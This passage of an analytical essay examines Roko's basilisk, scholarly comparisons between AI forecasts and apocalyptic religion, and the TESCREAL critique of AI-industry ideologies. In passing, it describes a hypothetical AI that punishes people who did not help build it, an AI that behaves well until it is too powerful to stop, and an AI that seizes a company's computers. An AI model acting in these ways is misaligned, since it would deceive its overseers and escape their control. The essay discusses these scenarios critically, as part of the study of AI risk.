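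Roko's AI was also supposed to be benevolent. An AI that did what humanity would want on reflection would be very unlikely to torture the people who had funded it. Yudkowsky put the probability of a Friendly AI doing this at about zero, and said he would build a different design if he expected a particular one to do it.

### Pascal's wager and the other possible AIs

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because a mistaken believer loses little but a mistaken disbeliever may suffer forever. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* notes a "slight technical hitch" in that people must make themselves believe for the sake of the reward. Roko's donors wouldn't have this difficulty, because a donation counts whatever the motive.

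The best-known objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only because it is a good bet. Similarly, one possible AI might punish people who didn't help, and another might punish those who did. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that a person would face each of these AIs. If helping costs the person 1 unit and the punishment is as bad as losing $H$ units, helping is the better choice only if

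$$(p - q)H > 1.$$

Roko later put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. If $p$ is 1/500 and $q$ is zero, a donor should help whenever the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the cost. If $q$ is also 1/500, no punishment is bad enough to make helping worthwhile. At least one person has taken the opposite threat seriously. The blogger Ziz LaSota wrote that she came to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her if she *persisted* in trying to save the world.

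This objection doesn't show that $p$ and $q$ are exactly equal. If the punishment is a million times as bad as the sacrifice, a difference between them of just over one in a million is enough to decide whether to help. Nobody can estimate the motives of imaginary AIs that precisely, so the calculation can't be used to make that decision. According to RationalWiki, Roko said in 2020 that his argument fails for the same reason as Pascal's.

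The comparison is also limited because people's bets don't affect whether God exists, whereas an AI can punish people only if somebody builds it. People who feared the basilisk could protect one another by refusing to build that kind of AI, as Roko had recommended.

### Five years of silence

Yudkowsky first responded by calling Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. Within about four hours of the post's appearance, he deleted it and the discussion below it. He banned the topic, writing in a notice quoted in Singler's *Don't read this post* (2016) that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko left the site. In a later message quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

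The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the basilisk famous. It also did little to help frightened readers, because the deleted comments contained many of the arguments against the threat. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article after distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help.

In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and that he had never thought a CEV-based AI would torture anyone. But he had worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked. He thought nobody could benefit from reading the argument, so the decent thing was to remove it. He had also been shocked that Roko published the idea while believing it might endanger people.

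His comments from 2010 support much of this. He told readers to ignore blackmail from distant AIs, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a greater motive to do "extremely evil things". Critics were wrong to conclude that he accepted Roko's argument, but they had good reason to think that he took some threat of this kind seriously.

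### How many readers were frightened

Roko's post mentioned one person at the institute who had suffered terrible nightmares about such an AI. Later stories about nervous breakdowns seem to exaggerate this remark. Yudkowsky's notice refers to "some readers" without giving a number, and RationalWiki gives no figure for the emails it received. The LessWrong contributor Gwern, quoted by the Alignment Forum, thought only a few members took the basilisk very seriously.

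The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers. RationalWiki reports that 8.8 per cent had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 11.8 per cent had felt it only because they worried about everything. Even a moment's unease counted. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, 93 had worried for a day or more and eight for longer than a month. Only 75 out of 1,469 thought Roko's argument was correct, and eight of those said they didn't know what it was.

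The survey was voluntary, and those who had been most upset might have left the community by then. Still, going by the figures, a few people seem to have suffered badly, while most never worried or soon got over it. In *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, members joked about the basilisk and suggested selling plush ones to raise money for MIRI.

### Singler's case for implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler has made the most careful case for treating the episode as religious, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). The paper appeared in a journal on implicit religion, the study of commitments that resemble religious ones among people who don't call them religious. Her sources include Yudkowsky's pages and comments, RationalWiki's copy of the post, press coverage and discussions from a Reddit forum about the basilisk.

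Singler is interested in how a community that mocks religion came to tell a story about an all-powerful being that judges people after death, not in whether Roko's reasoning was valid. She argues that members draw a moral boundary between their rationality and the faith of "Goddists", yet return to religious ideas when they imagine the Singularity as a being with purposes of its own. She told The Last Word on Nothing, in *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, that "this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes".

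She is right about the resemblance, and the members' atheism doesn't count against it. But her sources are better evidence of how people told the story than of how many believed it. Members couldn't discuss the basilisk freely on LessWrong for most of the period, and people who joined a forum about it were probably unusually interested. Her 2016 summary also makes Roko sound more certain than he was. She calls the superintelligence "hypothetical, but inevitable", whereas he wrote about what might follow *if* the Singularity went well.

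By leaving the logic aside, Singler also omits an important difference between the basilisk and religious teaching about hell. Churches that teach hell tell their members that the danger is real, whereas LessWrong's founder said that Roko was wrong, and most members who gave an opinion agreed.

### A rejected idea built from accepted ones

The basilisk was therefore not a doctrine of the movement. Roko meant it as an objection to the movement's plan, and critics have not produced an example of anyone using it to ask for donations. In the 2016 survey, people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI. But people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate.

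Roko was an insider, and RationalWiki reports that he was an intern at the institute at the time. He took CEV and timeless decision theory from Yudkowsky, and the belief that more people died with every day of delay was older than either. The rejection of the basilisk was similar to a church's rejection of a heresy that its own teachings made possible.

The episode also shows how much authority Yudkowsky had. In 2000 he had denied having any over other Singularitarians, but from 2010 he was able to keep the basilisk off the community's main website for five years. One member wrote in the 2014 discussion that he still trusted Yudkowsky's judgement "way over my own", although the affair had helped him see that Yudkowsky was human. Others told this member to work on his hero worship.

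Donors were under pressure even without the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, the institute used to claim that it saved eight lives for every dollar it received. Anyone who believed this could feel responsible for eight deaths after spending a dollar on coffee. The day before he posted the basilisk, Roko wrote about donors who felt guilty for neglecting the people they loved, and about some whose partners had threatened to leave because they were giving too much away.

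## The religious-studies case that AI forecasts repeat apocalyptic belief

Most LessWrong readers rejected the basilisk, so it is weak evidence of what they expected to happen. Several scholars of religion have studied forecasts that people did believe. They argue that the hope of escaping death with the help of intelligent machines has the same structure as Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world, and that the resemblance is not a coincidence.

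### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, made the fullest case that AI forecasts repeat apocalyptic belief. He used "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the belief that people will soon leave their bodies and live forever as minds in machines. He wrote an article about it in 2008 and a book in 2010. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* describes how far the belief had spread (Geraci, 2010).

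Strictly speaking, an apocalypse is a text in which God reveals hidden things. Geraci compared the forecasts with ancient examples such as the Book of Revelation and the Jewish books of 1 Enoch and 4 Ezra. In his account, their writers believed that God would soon defeat the evil that made good people suffer and then found a perfect kingdom. Human bodies were too tainted by sin to live there, so people would receive new ones like those of angels.

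Simon Robinson, who set up a centre in Bedford, England, for studying such movements, later helped Geraci to introduce a collection of papers on the subject. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reduces the comparison to four features:

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good is at war with evil. | The mind is valuable, and the body holds it back. |
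| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers. | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. |
| A new world | God founds a perfect kingdom. | Intelligent machines fill the universe with thought. |
| New bodies | People receive glorified bodies. | People copy their minds into machines. |

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this vision in the 1970s and 1980s, and Kurzweil made it popular. Moravec expected robots to first give people an easy life on Earth, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Later, human minds would move into machines and spread across the universe in a "Mind Fire". Geraci sees the influence of Revelation in these two stages because, in that book, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old Earth with a new one.

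The forecasts even include resurrection. Moravec and Kurzweil think future computers could simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals. If they are right, people who die before such computers exist still have some hope of living again.

Geraci's main sources are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He also draws on Marvin Minsky, Hugo de Garis, Kevin Warwick and David Levy, who wrote about intelligent machines for general readers. None of them was a Friendly AI writer, so Geraci's thesis doesn't automatically apply to Yudkowsky. Moravec, for example, thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it, whereas Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning people not to rely on such market pressure.

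### Did the forecasters inherit the pattern?

People who face the same problem can arrive at similar ideas independently. Nearly everyone fears death, and anyone who imagines a technology powerful enough to end it might also imagine eternal life in a perfect world without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

Geraci thinks the forecasters took the pattern from the culture around them. Almost all of them reject the God of the Bible, but in his view they use biblical themes of salvation to give their books authority. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. He was already a successful inventor when he began to use religious language, as in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) that Kurzweil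 became widely known as a thinker only after that change.

This is good evidence that religious language attracts readers, but weaker evidence about where the forecasts came from, because an author can work out a prediction from graphs of computer prices and then choose a title that will sell.

Geraci's better argument is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, the native Japanese religion, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and things people have made. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for celebrations of the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, although he doubted anyone could be sure a robot would ever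 be conscious. Geraci concludes that people with different religious backgrounds tell different stories about robots, and that the Japanese stories put less emphasis on escaping the body.

Japan did not produce the same apocalyptic forecasts, which suggests that thinking about intelligent machines does not always lead to them. Religion may not explain the difference, though, because Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and one country is a small sample. Geraci admits that researchers have no idea how India's religions might affect its robotics, and that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to copy their minds into robots. A stronger test would compare forecasters who grew up in different religions, ideally using forecasts they made before reading Kurzweil.

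Geraci was more concerned with the influence of these ideas than with whether they were correct. He reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate course, and that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of funding nanotechnology. Apocalyptic AI books seem to have mattered more to robotics enthusiasts than to the people who built robots. In Geraci's survey, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one, but when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims.

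The pattern also fits some transhumanists better than others. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, separates those who want to improve people now, for example with drugs and gene therapy, from those who hope to live forever in computers. She considers the first group secular and the second apocalyptic. Kurzweil belongs to both, since he relies on medicine to keep people alive until they can live in computers.

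### The Rapture and the six epochs

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner thought it was better to compare Kurzweil with people today who expect the end of the world than with ancient prophets. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner) compares him with Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, three popular American Christian writers whose books may have sold more than 100 million copies in total.

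Lindsey's forecast is the closest match to Kurzweil's. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), he and Carole Carlson predicted that the Rapture would come almost without warning. The next seven years would begin calmly and end in chaos and war, followed by a thousand years of peace. Christ would then take apart the atoms of our galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads until the whole universe is awake. Cole-Turner found that both men expected enormous changes within a generation, in separate stages that people could know about in advance.

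Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about who causes the changes. In Lindsey's version, God and Satan fight, and ordinary people can only choose a side. Kurzweil expects people to start the process with technology, although superhuman intelligence takes over later. His universe has no creator, and if anything like God exists in it, it appears at the end, as a result of history.

Warren's beliefs are further from Kurzweil's. He told his readers that life on Earth is a test and a preparation for eternity, and that God wants people to become good but not to become gods. Kurzweil hopes to give people greater abilities without requiring them to improve morally first, so a faster brain might just make a cruel person better at cruelty.

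### Hope, despair and a war between good and evil

Singler observed hopeful transhumanists at a two-day conference at a British university. In a 2018 lecture in Bedford, which she later published, she compared the conference with the fears that people express about AI online. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argued that anxiety lies behind both.

About sixty people attended the conference, most of them students, with four men for every woman. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, said technology should remove suffering from all sentient beings and wanted it to raise people's normal level of happiness from birth. When someone mentioned *Brave New World*, in which a government keeps people content with a drug, E replied that happier people would be more active and more likely to explore. The group imagined a future among the stars and said little about what overpopulation might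 do to the planet they would leave behind. When Singler suggested that their search for an ultimate source of "the good" sounded like talk about God, they firmly denied it.

During the conference, the program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. One speaker was delighted because he had won a bet on when a computer would do this. Someone who had watched the match wrote online that they were now scared. Singler compares this fear to the unease people feel about things that don't fit their usual categories. People expect to find minds in other people, and are frightened when one seems to appear in a machine.

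Her observations show how the same event can produce hope in one person and dread in another. They are much weaker evidence that transhumanists in general have a religion, because they come from one small student conference. E also promised his paradise to every creature that can suffer, rather than to a chosen few.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, examined how such emotions affect people's judgement in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that also contains Yudkowsky's argument about unfriendly AI. Some Christians think that Christ will return before the thousand years of peace, while others think that people must first build the better world themselves. The first belief can make people passive and the second can make them overconfident, and Hughes saw similar tendencies in responses to modern dangers. But he also thought millennial hopes could push slow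 institutions to do something useful. He wanted to keep that energy without the magical thinking and sectarianism that often come with it.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi was less sympathetic. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he assigned people who expect an intelligence explosion to a mock "Church of Singularitarians" and called their outlook Manichean, after Mani, a prophet in third-century Persia who taught that good and evil are two powers at war for the world. Floridi thought Singularitarians saw AI in the same way and frightened people by insisting on action before it was too late. He also invented a "Church of AItheists" for those who deny that real machine intelligence is possible, and considered both churches mistaken. His division into two churches is a little odd, since he begins a similar essay, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is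 H.A.L* (Floridi), by complaining that philosophers are too fond of dichotomies.

Floridi's charge fits the belief that only two outcomes are possible, but it doesn't fit the usual account of unfriendly AI, which has no evil power in it. Mani's darkness is an enemy of the light, whereas Yudkowsky's paperclip machine is indifferent to the people it kills.

Floridi also objected that machines with real intelligence were "utterly implausible". His examples of what AI could do were Siri, a robot vacuum cleaner and a thermostat, so his verdict should be reconsidered now that programs can carry out long projects by themselves. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi) describes AI as successful agency without intelligence and calls Singularity scenarios distracting at best and irresponsible at worst. But successful agency is enough to make an unfriendly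 AI dangerous, because a machine that can take over a company's computers is no safer if it doesn't understand what it is doing.

### What a resemblance can show

Singularitarians have often answered such comparisons, and the blogger Steven Kaas called his answer "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". They usually argue that their forecast describes a mechanism, which the Rapture lacks. They also point out that someone who does nothing about AI will still benefit if other people prevent a disaster, whereas getting into heaven requires a person's own faith. Whether machines will ever have such power is a question of fact, regardless of what anybody hopes.

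Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea that benzene molecules are rings came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the theory because it explained their experiments. Similarly, Kurzweil's forecasts could be true even if he had copied all of them from Revelation. Geraci doesn't claim otherwise, and he says the religious content matters whether or not the predictions are accurate.

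Still, a resemblance can be evidence if false forecasts have it more often than true ones. Let $R$ mean that a forecast resembles an apocalypse. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid R)}{P(\text{false} \mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{true})}{P(R \mid \text{false})}.$$

Suppose that someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a forecast is true, which is a probability of 20 per cent. They believe that 90 per cent of false forecasts of this kind resemble an apocalypse but only 30 per cent of true ones do. (The numbers are invented.) The odds then fall to

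$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{30}{90} = \frac{1}{12},$$

or about 8 per cent. If true forecasts resemble an apocalypse just as often as false ones, the resemblance changes nothing.

Some features that a forecast shares with religion are therefore stronger evidence against it than others. A true warning that everyone might die would also be urgent and describe a total change, so those features are weak evidence. A promise of safety only to believers would be much more suspicious. Even then, someone who has already lowered their estimate of the forecast's probability because of a weakness in the technical arguments shouldn't lower it again for the same weakness.

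The comparison is more useful for understanding the forecasters. It suggests motives, such as the fear of death, that might make a weak argument seem strong to them. It explains why some phrases persuade readers who have little interest in graphs. It can also show what forecasters neglect. People who think of the body as a container for the mind may not ask whether a mind could work without one, and people who expect to leave the Earth may care too little about its condition. Critics can check for each of these mistakes without deciding whether the Singularity is coming.

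In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011), Cannon isn't embarrassed by the resemblance to religion. He agrees that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but thinks it is compatible with religious views, and he takes Kurzweil's success as a sign that religion is evolving rather than dying out. If he is right, calling a forecast religious doesn't count against it.

### Testing the comparison

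AI forecasts most closely match apocalyptic belief in their urgency and their expectation of total change. Lindsey, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all expected the world to be unrecognisable within a lifetime or so. But an astronomer who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would make a similar prediction and want people to listen right away.

*Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence* (Cannon, 2008) describes three attitudes that people take towards a Messiah. Some wait for him, others prepare the conditions for his arrival, and a few identify with him and try to bring about salvation themselves. Most early Singularitarians took the second attitude, since they hoped to build a Friendly AI that would then bring about salvation. Cannon prefers the third and, much as Kurzweil does, wants people to enhance themselves instead of relying on a separate machine. He admits that some people who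 identify with the Messiah are "rightly considered lunatics", but he thinks others are taking responsibility for everyone's welfare.

The comparison with the Messiah is poor in one important respect, because believers trust him and don't have to check his values before he arrives. Friendly AI writers worry constantly that they will build the wrong saviour, and they expect it to kill them if they do. The closest figure in Lindsey's story is the Antichrist, a ruler who brings peace and prosperity for a few years before revealing himself as evil, much as an AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

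In Christian accounts of the last judgement, people's fates depend on their faith or conduct. Neither matters in Yudkowsky's two outcomes, since an unfriendly AI would kill everyone and a Friendly AI would try to help everyone. Roko's basilisk did judge people, which is part of why it makes a good story but poorly represents what the movement believed.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that believers get an afterlife because they will "be on the inside track when the singularity happens". When LessWrong readers discussed this claim, one could remember meeting only one person with a similar view. That person thought only people who had contributed to the technology would *deserve* to benefit, though he didn't quite say that everyone else would be left out. His example shows that the idea can occur to people in the movement, but not that it is a doctrine.

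The Panacea Society, a religious group that began in Bedford in 1919, is a much clearer case. Its members believed that Mabel Barltrop was the daughter of God and that the Garden of Eden had been in their town. According to Geraci and Robinson, most were wealthy single women or widows, and a person without money or position could join only as a servant. The last member, who died in 2012, had expected to live forever in Bedford with Jesus and about seventy fellow members, who she believed were waiting on Uranus. Nothing in the Singularitarian Principles resembles this. Rich people could get Kurzweil's treatments first, but he presents that as a temporary problem with prices.

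Some religious beliefs also have no elect. Christian universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone. Bell comes close to this view. He doubts that a loving God would create billions of people in order to send them to hell, and he seems to allow them almost endless chances to accept God after death. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to help all beings reach enlightenment. Yudkowsky's best future, in which every human being lives and grows forever, has more in common with these beliefs than with Calvinism. A critic can therefore call his hope religious without accusing him of promising salvation only to a chosen few.

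First Things argues that belief in the Singularity rests on faith, which the New Testament defines as "the substance of things hoped for, the evidence of things not seen". By this definition, a person who pays into a pension also has faith, because they are relying on a future nobody has seen. The word is more useful for a belief that people would keep whatever happened. Kurzweil's forecasts can be tested, because he has published dates, and some have turned out to be wrong. But the general expectation that a Singularity will happen eventually is very hard to disprove, so a person could hold it for life.

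Religious people take part in rituals such as prayer, communal worship, and church weddings and funerals, while Singularitarians mostly argued on mailing lists. Geraci still counts transhumanism as religious because he uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition seems broad enough to also include superhero comics and the debate about animal rights.

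Singler found something closer to a ritual in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong and aims to do good as efficiently as possible. Its members can pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, which she compares to a church tithe. The comparison is good, although the pledge doesn't mention AI and members can keep it by paying for malaria nets. The Shinto priests who blessed factory robots were performing a ritual in the ordinary sense.

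### When the date passes

Critics often say that believers cling more tightly to a prophecy after it fails. They usually have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. Festinger's team secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted a great flood for December 1954 and said that flying saucers would rescue her followers. They reported that when no flood came, the group kept its beliefs and began trying to convert the public.

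This study is no longer safe to rely on. In 2025, Thomas Kelly published a re-examination based on newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date, and that it broke up soon afterwards and Martin took back her claims. He also found that the researchers had interfered. One of them, Henry Riecken, had posed as a spiritual authority and helped cause the events the book describes. If Kelly is right, the group best known for doubling down on a failed prophecy actually gave up on it.

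Other believers have kept a prophecy alive by reinterpreting it. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, said in old age that she was carrying a holy child, but when she died in 1814 an autopsy found no pregnancy. A century later, the Panacea Society decided Barltrop was the child. Cole-Turner describes a slower adjustment among the first Christians, who expected the dead to rise within a few decades. Later generations kept the hope but stopped expecting the resurrection so soon. Lindsey thought the prophesied events might all happen within about forty years of Israel's foundation in 1948. Warren, writing after that period had ended, told his readers that guessing the date was futile.

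Some Singularitarian forecasts have also failed. Kurzweil postponed his medical dates and kept the rest of his timetable. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnological weapons by about 2010, and when they didn't appear, he didn't claim they had arrived in some invisible form. By then he had already changed his mind about a more important question, whether a superintelligence would be good by default. He eventually went from urging people to build one quickly to asking them to stop, which would be an unusual reversal for a believer who only wanted to protect a prophecy.

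He still thinks that superintelligence will transform or destroy the world, so a sceptic could reply that he has kept the central expectation. But forecasters in other fields also revise their dates without giving up their theories. An epidemiologist who expected a flu pandemic in 2015 was wrong about the year but may still be right that one will come. A revision looks more like those of Southcott's followers if it makes the forecast harder to test, and more like the epidemiologist's if it follows from new evidence and sets another date that could turn out to be wrong. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Vinge's of 2030 are both close, so people will soon see how the believers respond.

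## The charge that a small elite expects to rule or to benefit

Some critics worry more about who gains from AI forecasts than about whether the forecasts resemble prophecy. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, raised this concern in *Future of AI 5*, a May 2016 blog post about people he called "Singularians". He wrote that people in much of the debate about AI treated the Singularity as "the day of judgment" and worried about "the process by which the chosen will be anointed". Priests were once close to the powerful, but Lawrence thought that people who promised the Singularity now held high office themselves, in leading companies and some top universities.

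Lawrence's example was DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought amid warnings about AI doom. DeepMind had made an agreement with the Royal Free hospital for data on 1.6 million patients, and nobody had consulted them. Lawrence believed the company meant well, but he thought talk of a coming judgement distracted people from the present danger that ordinary algorithms would restrict freedoms they already had.

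Lawrence doesn't say who the chosen are. The heaven he finds in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is a "galactic inheritance" and the hell is death by killer robot, and neither involves a favoured group. So the line about anointing works as satire, but not as a report of anyone's beliefs. His point about influence is more serious, since people can dominate a debate without expecting to be among a chosen few.

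The charge of elitism combines three accusations, which need different evidence:

1. Believers expect a superintelligence to treat them better than other people.
2. They think that they are uniquely fit to build it, or to decide who may.
3. They will gain wealth and power from the work, whatever they believe.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for seven ideologies that they think drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

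| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should extend human life and abilities. |
| Extropianism | People should overcome their natural limits and spread into space. |
| Singularitarianism | The Singularity is desirable, and people should help to bring it about. |
| Cosmism (the modern version) | Humans will merge with technology and achieve most of what religions promise. |
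| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better. The community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. |
| Longtermism | Improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities. |

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They trace the moral outlook behind the AI race back through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957. He was also an outspoken eugenicist, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), and Torres considers transhumanism the core of the bundle.

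Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that its members use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build AI systems for defined tasks, test each one for safety, and stop trying to build a single all-knowing system.

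Their conclusion about power depends on what a very large prize does to moral arithmetic. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and that some project would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. A longtermist who counts every life equally would credit the project with saving

$$10^{12} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{6}$$

lives, or one million. The project could then cost hundreds of thousands of lives today and still look worthwhile. Torres asks what anyone who reasons like this would refuse to do for the sake of paradise. An optimist could use the sum to excuse a company that ignores the public, and a pessimist could use it to argue that only the most careful people should control AI.

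Torres also points to personal and financial ties between these movements and the AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start the company. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company" because many of its founders and early funders had links to effective altruism. One of those funders, Holden Karnofsky, had once condemned the Singularity Institute's plan as a reckless bet. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president.

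Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, became a transhumanist and then turned against the movement. They now describe themself as an "ardent apostate". This history gives them unusual knowledge of the movement and also a personal quarrel with it.

### What survives the reply in Asterisk

The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community and so also has a side in the dispute.

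Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would see as very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

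But people who share some assumptions may not share an ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever, and Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the theory was "highly polemical" and ignored other strands in the history of AI.

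Brennan also thinks that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments too literally. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant trades to find out where their principles fail, and most longtermists treat a sum like the one above as a paradox to solve. They usually don't need such a sum to justify worrying about extinction, because a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion living people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, even without counting the unborn. Torres would presumably worry too if they expected AI to cause extinction within thirty years, so the disagreement is mostly about facts.

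Brennan hardly addresses the claim about eugenics. Huxley's role is historical fact, and a trace of the same concern appears in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. The list includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that talented people have too few children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant. But we can't infer what people want now from where their ideas came from. To show that contempt for disabled or poor people is widespread in the movement, critics need evidence about its members today, and a few ugly quotations aren't enough.

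The claim about concentrated power withstands criticism best, and it doesn't depend on grouping seven ideologies together. Brennan lists the activities that alarm Torres, such as fundraising, advising governments and courting influential people, and replies that every social movement does these things. That is true, but most movements don't also supply staff and money to companies building the technology they warn about. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025) quotes the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman as saying that rationalists and effective altruists built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem" to spread their ideas. In late 2023, board members with ties to both movements removed Altman as head of OpenAI, the leading AI company, because they didn't trust him to build AI for everyone's benefit. They didn't have enough influence to keep him out, and he returned within days.

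Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a related case that relies less on ancestry in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks that technology billionaires believe in salvation through technology, and that the belief suits them because it turns every problem into one that technology can solve, promises endless growth and therefore endless profit, and lets them imagine escaping all limits, including death. Becker's training equips him to explain why cities on Mars would be miserable or impossible, but it helps less with AI. The belief's convenience is a reason to check it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

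### Whether believers expect special treatment

Very little in these sources suggests that believers expect a better fate than other people. Torres describes the promise as immortality in a paradise without suffering, but doesn't claim that only believers can enter. Longtermists are even less like an elect, because the people who gain most from their priorities do not exist yet. Torres has good reason to worry that present people could lose out to these imaginary ones, but living longtermists would share any sacrifice with everyone else alive.

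Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, have shown still less interest in saving themselves. They declared on one of their early websites that they had "no affinity for biological humans". Readers may find this repellent, but it offers no privileges to the people who wrote it, since they are biological humans too.

The clearest exception is Way of the Future, a tiny church founded to worship AI by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars. Its website said that it might be important for machines "to see who is friendly to their cause and who is not", and that the church planned to keep track of who had helped. That comes very close to a doctrine of the elect. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining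 money, more than $172,000, to a civil-rights fund. He announced a revival in November 2023 and claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Even that many would be very few compared with the number of people who work on AI.

### Whom the companies trust to build it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected the role of prophet. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that many AI leaders talk as if their mission were to bring about the new world alone, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms, or to see companies as shaping the world by themselves.

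Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for both a belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risks. He thinks sensational voices prevailed in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and provoked a backlash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but objected to "doomerism" as a slur on people who worry about AI.

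Other readers have found religious language in Amodei's own writing. *Machina Deus* points to the end of the 2024 essay, where he calls a better future "a thing of transcendent beauty" that people can play a small part in making real. The phrase is weak evidence, since people also call mountains and music transcendent. Mark Zuckerberg made a broader complaint while promoting Meta's AI. He said that people who talk about building one true AI almost seem to think "they're creating God or something", a remark quoted in Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*.

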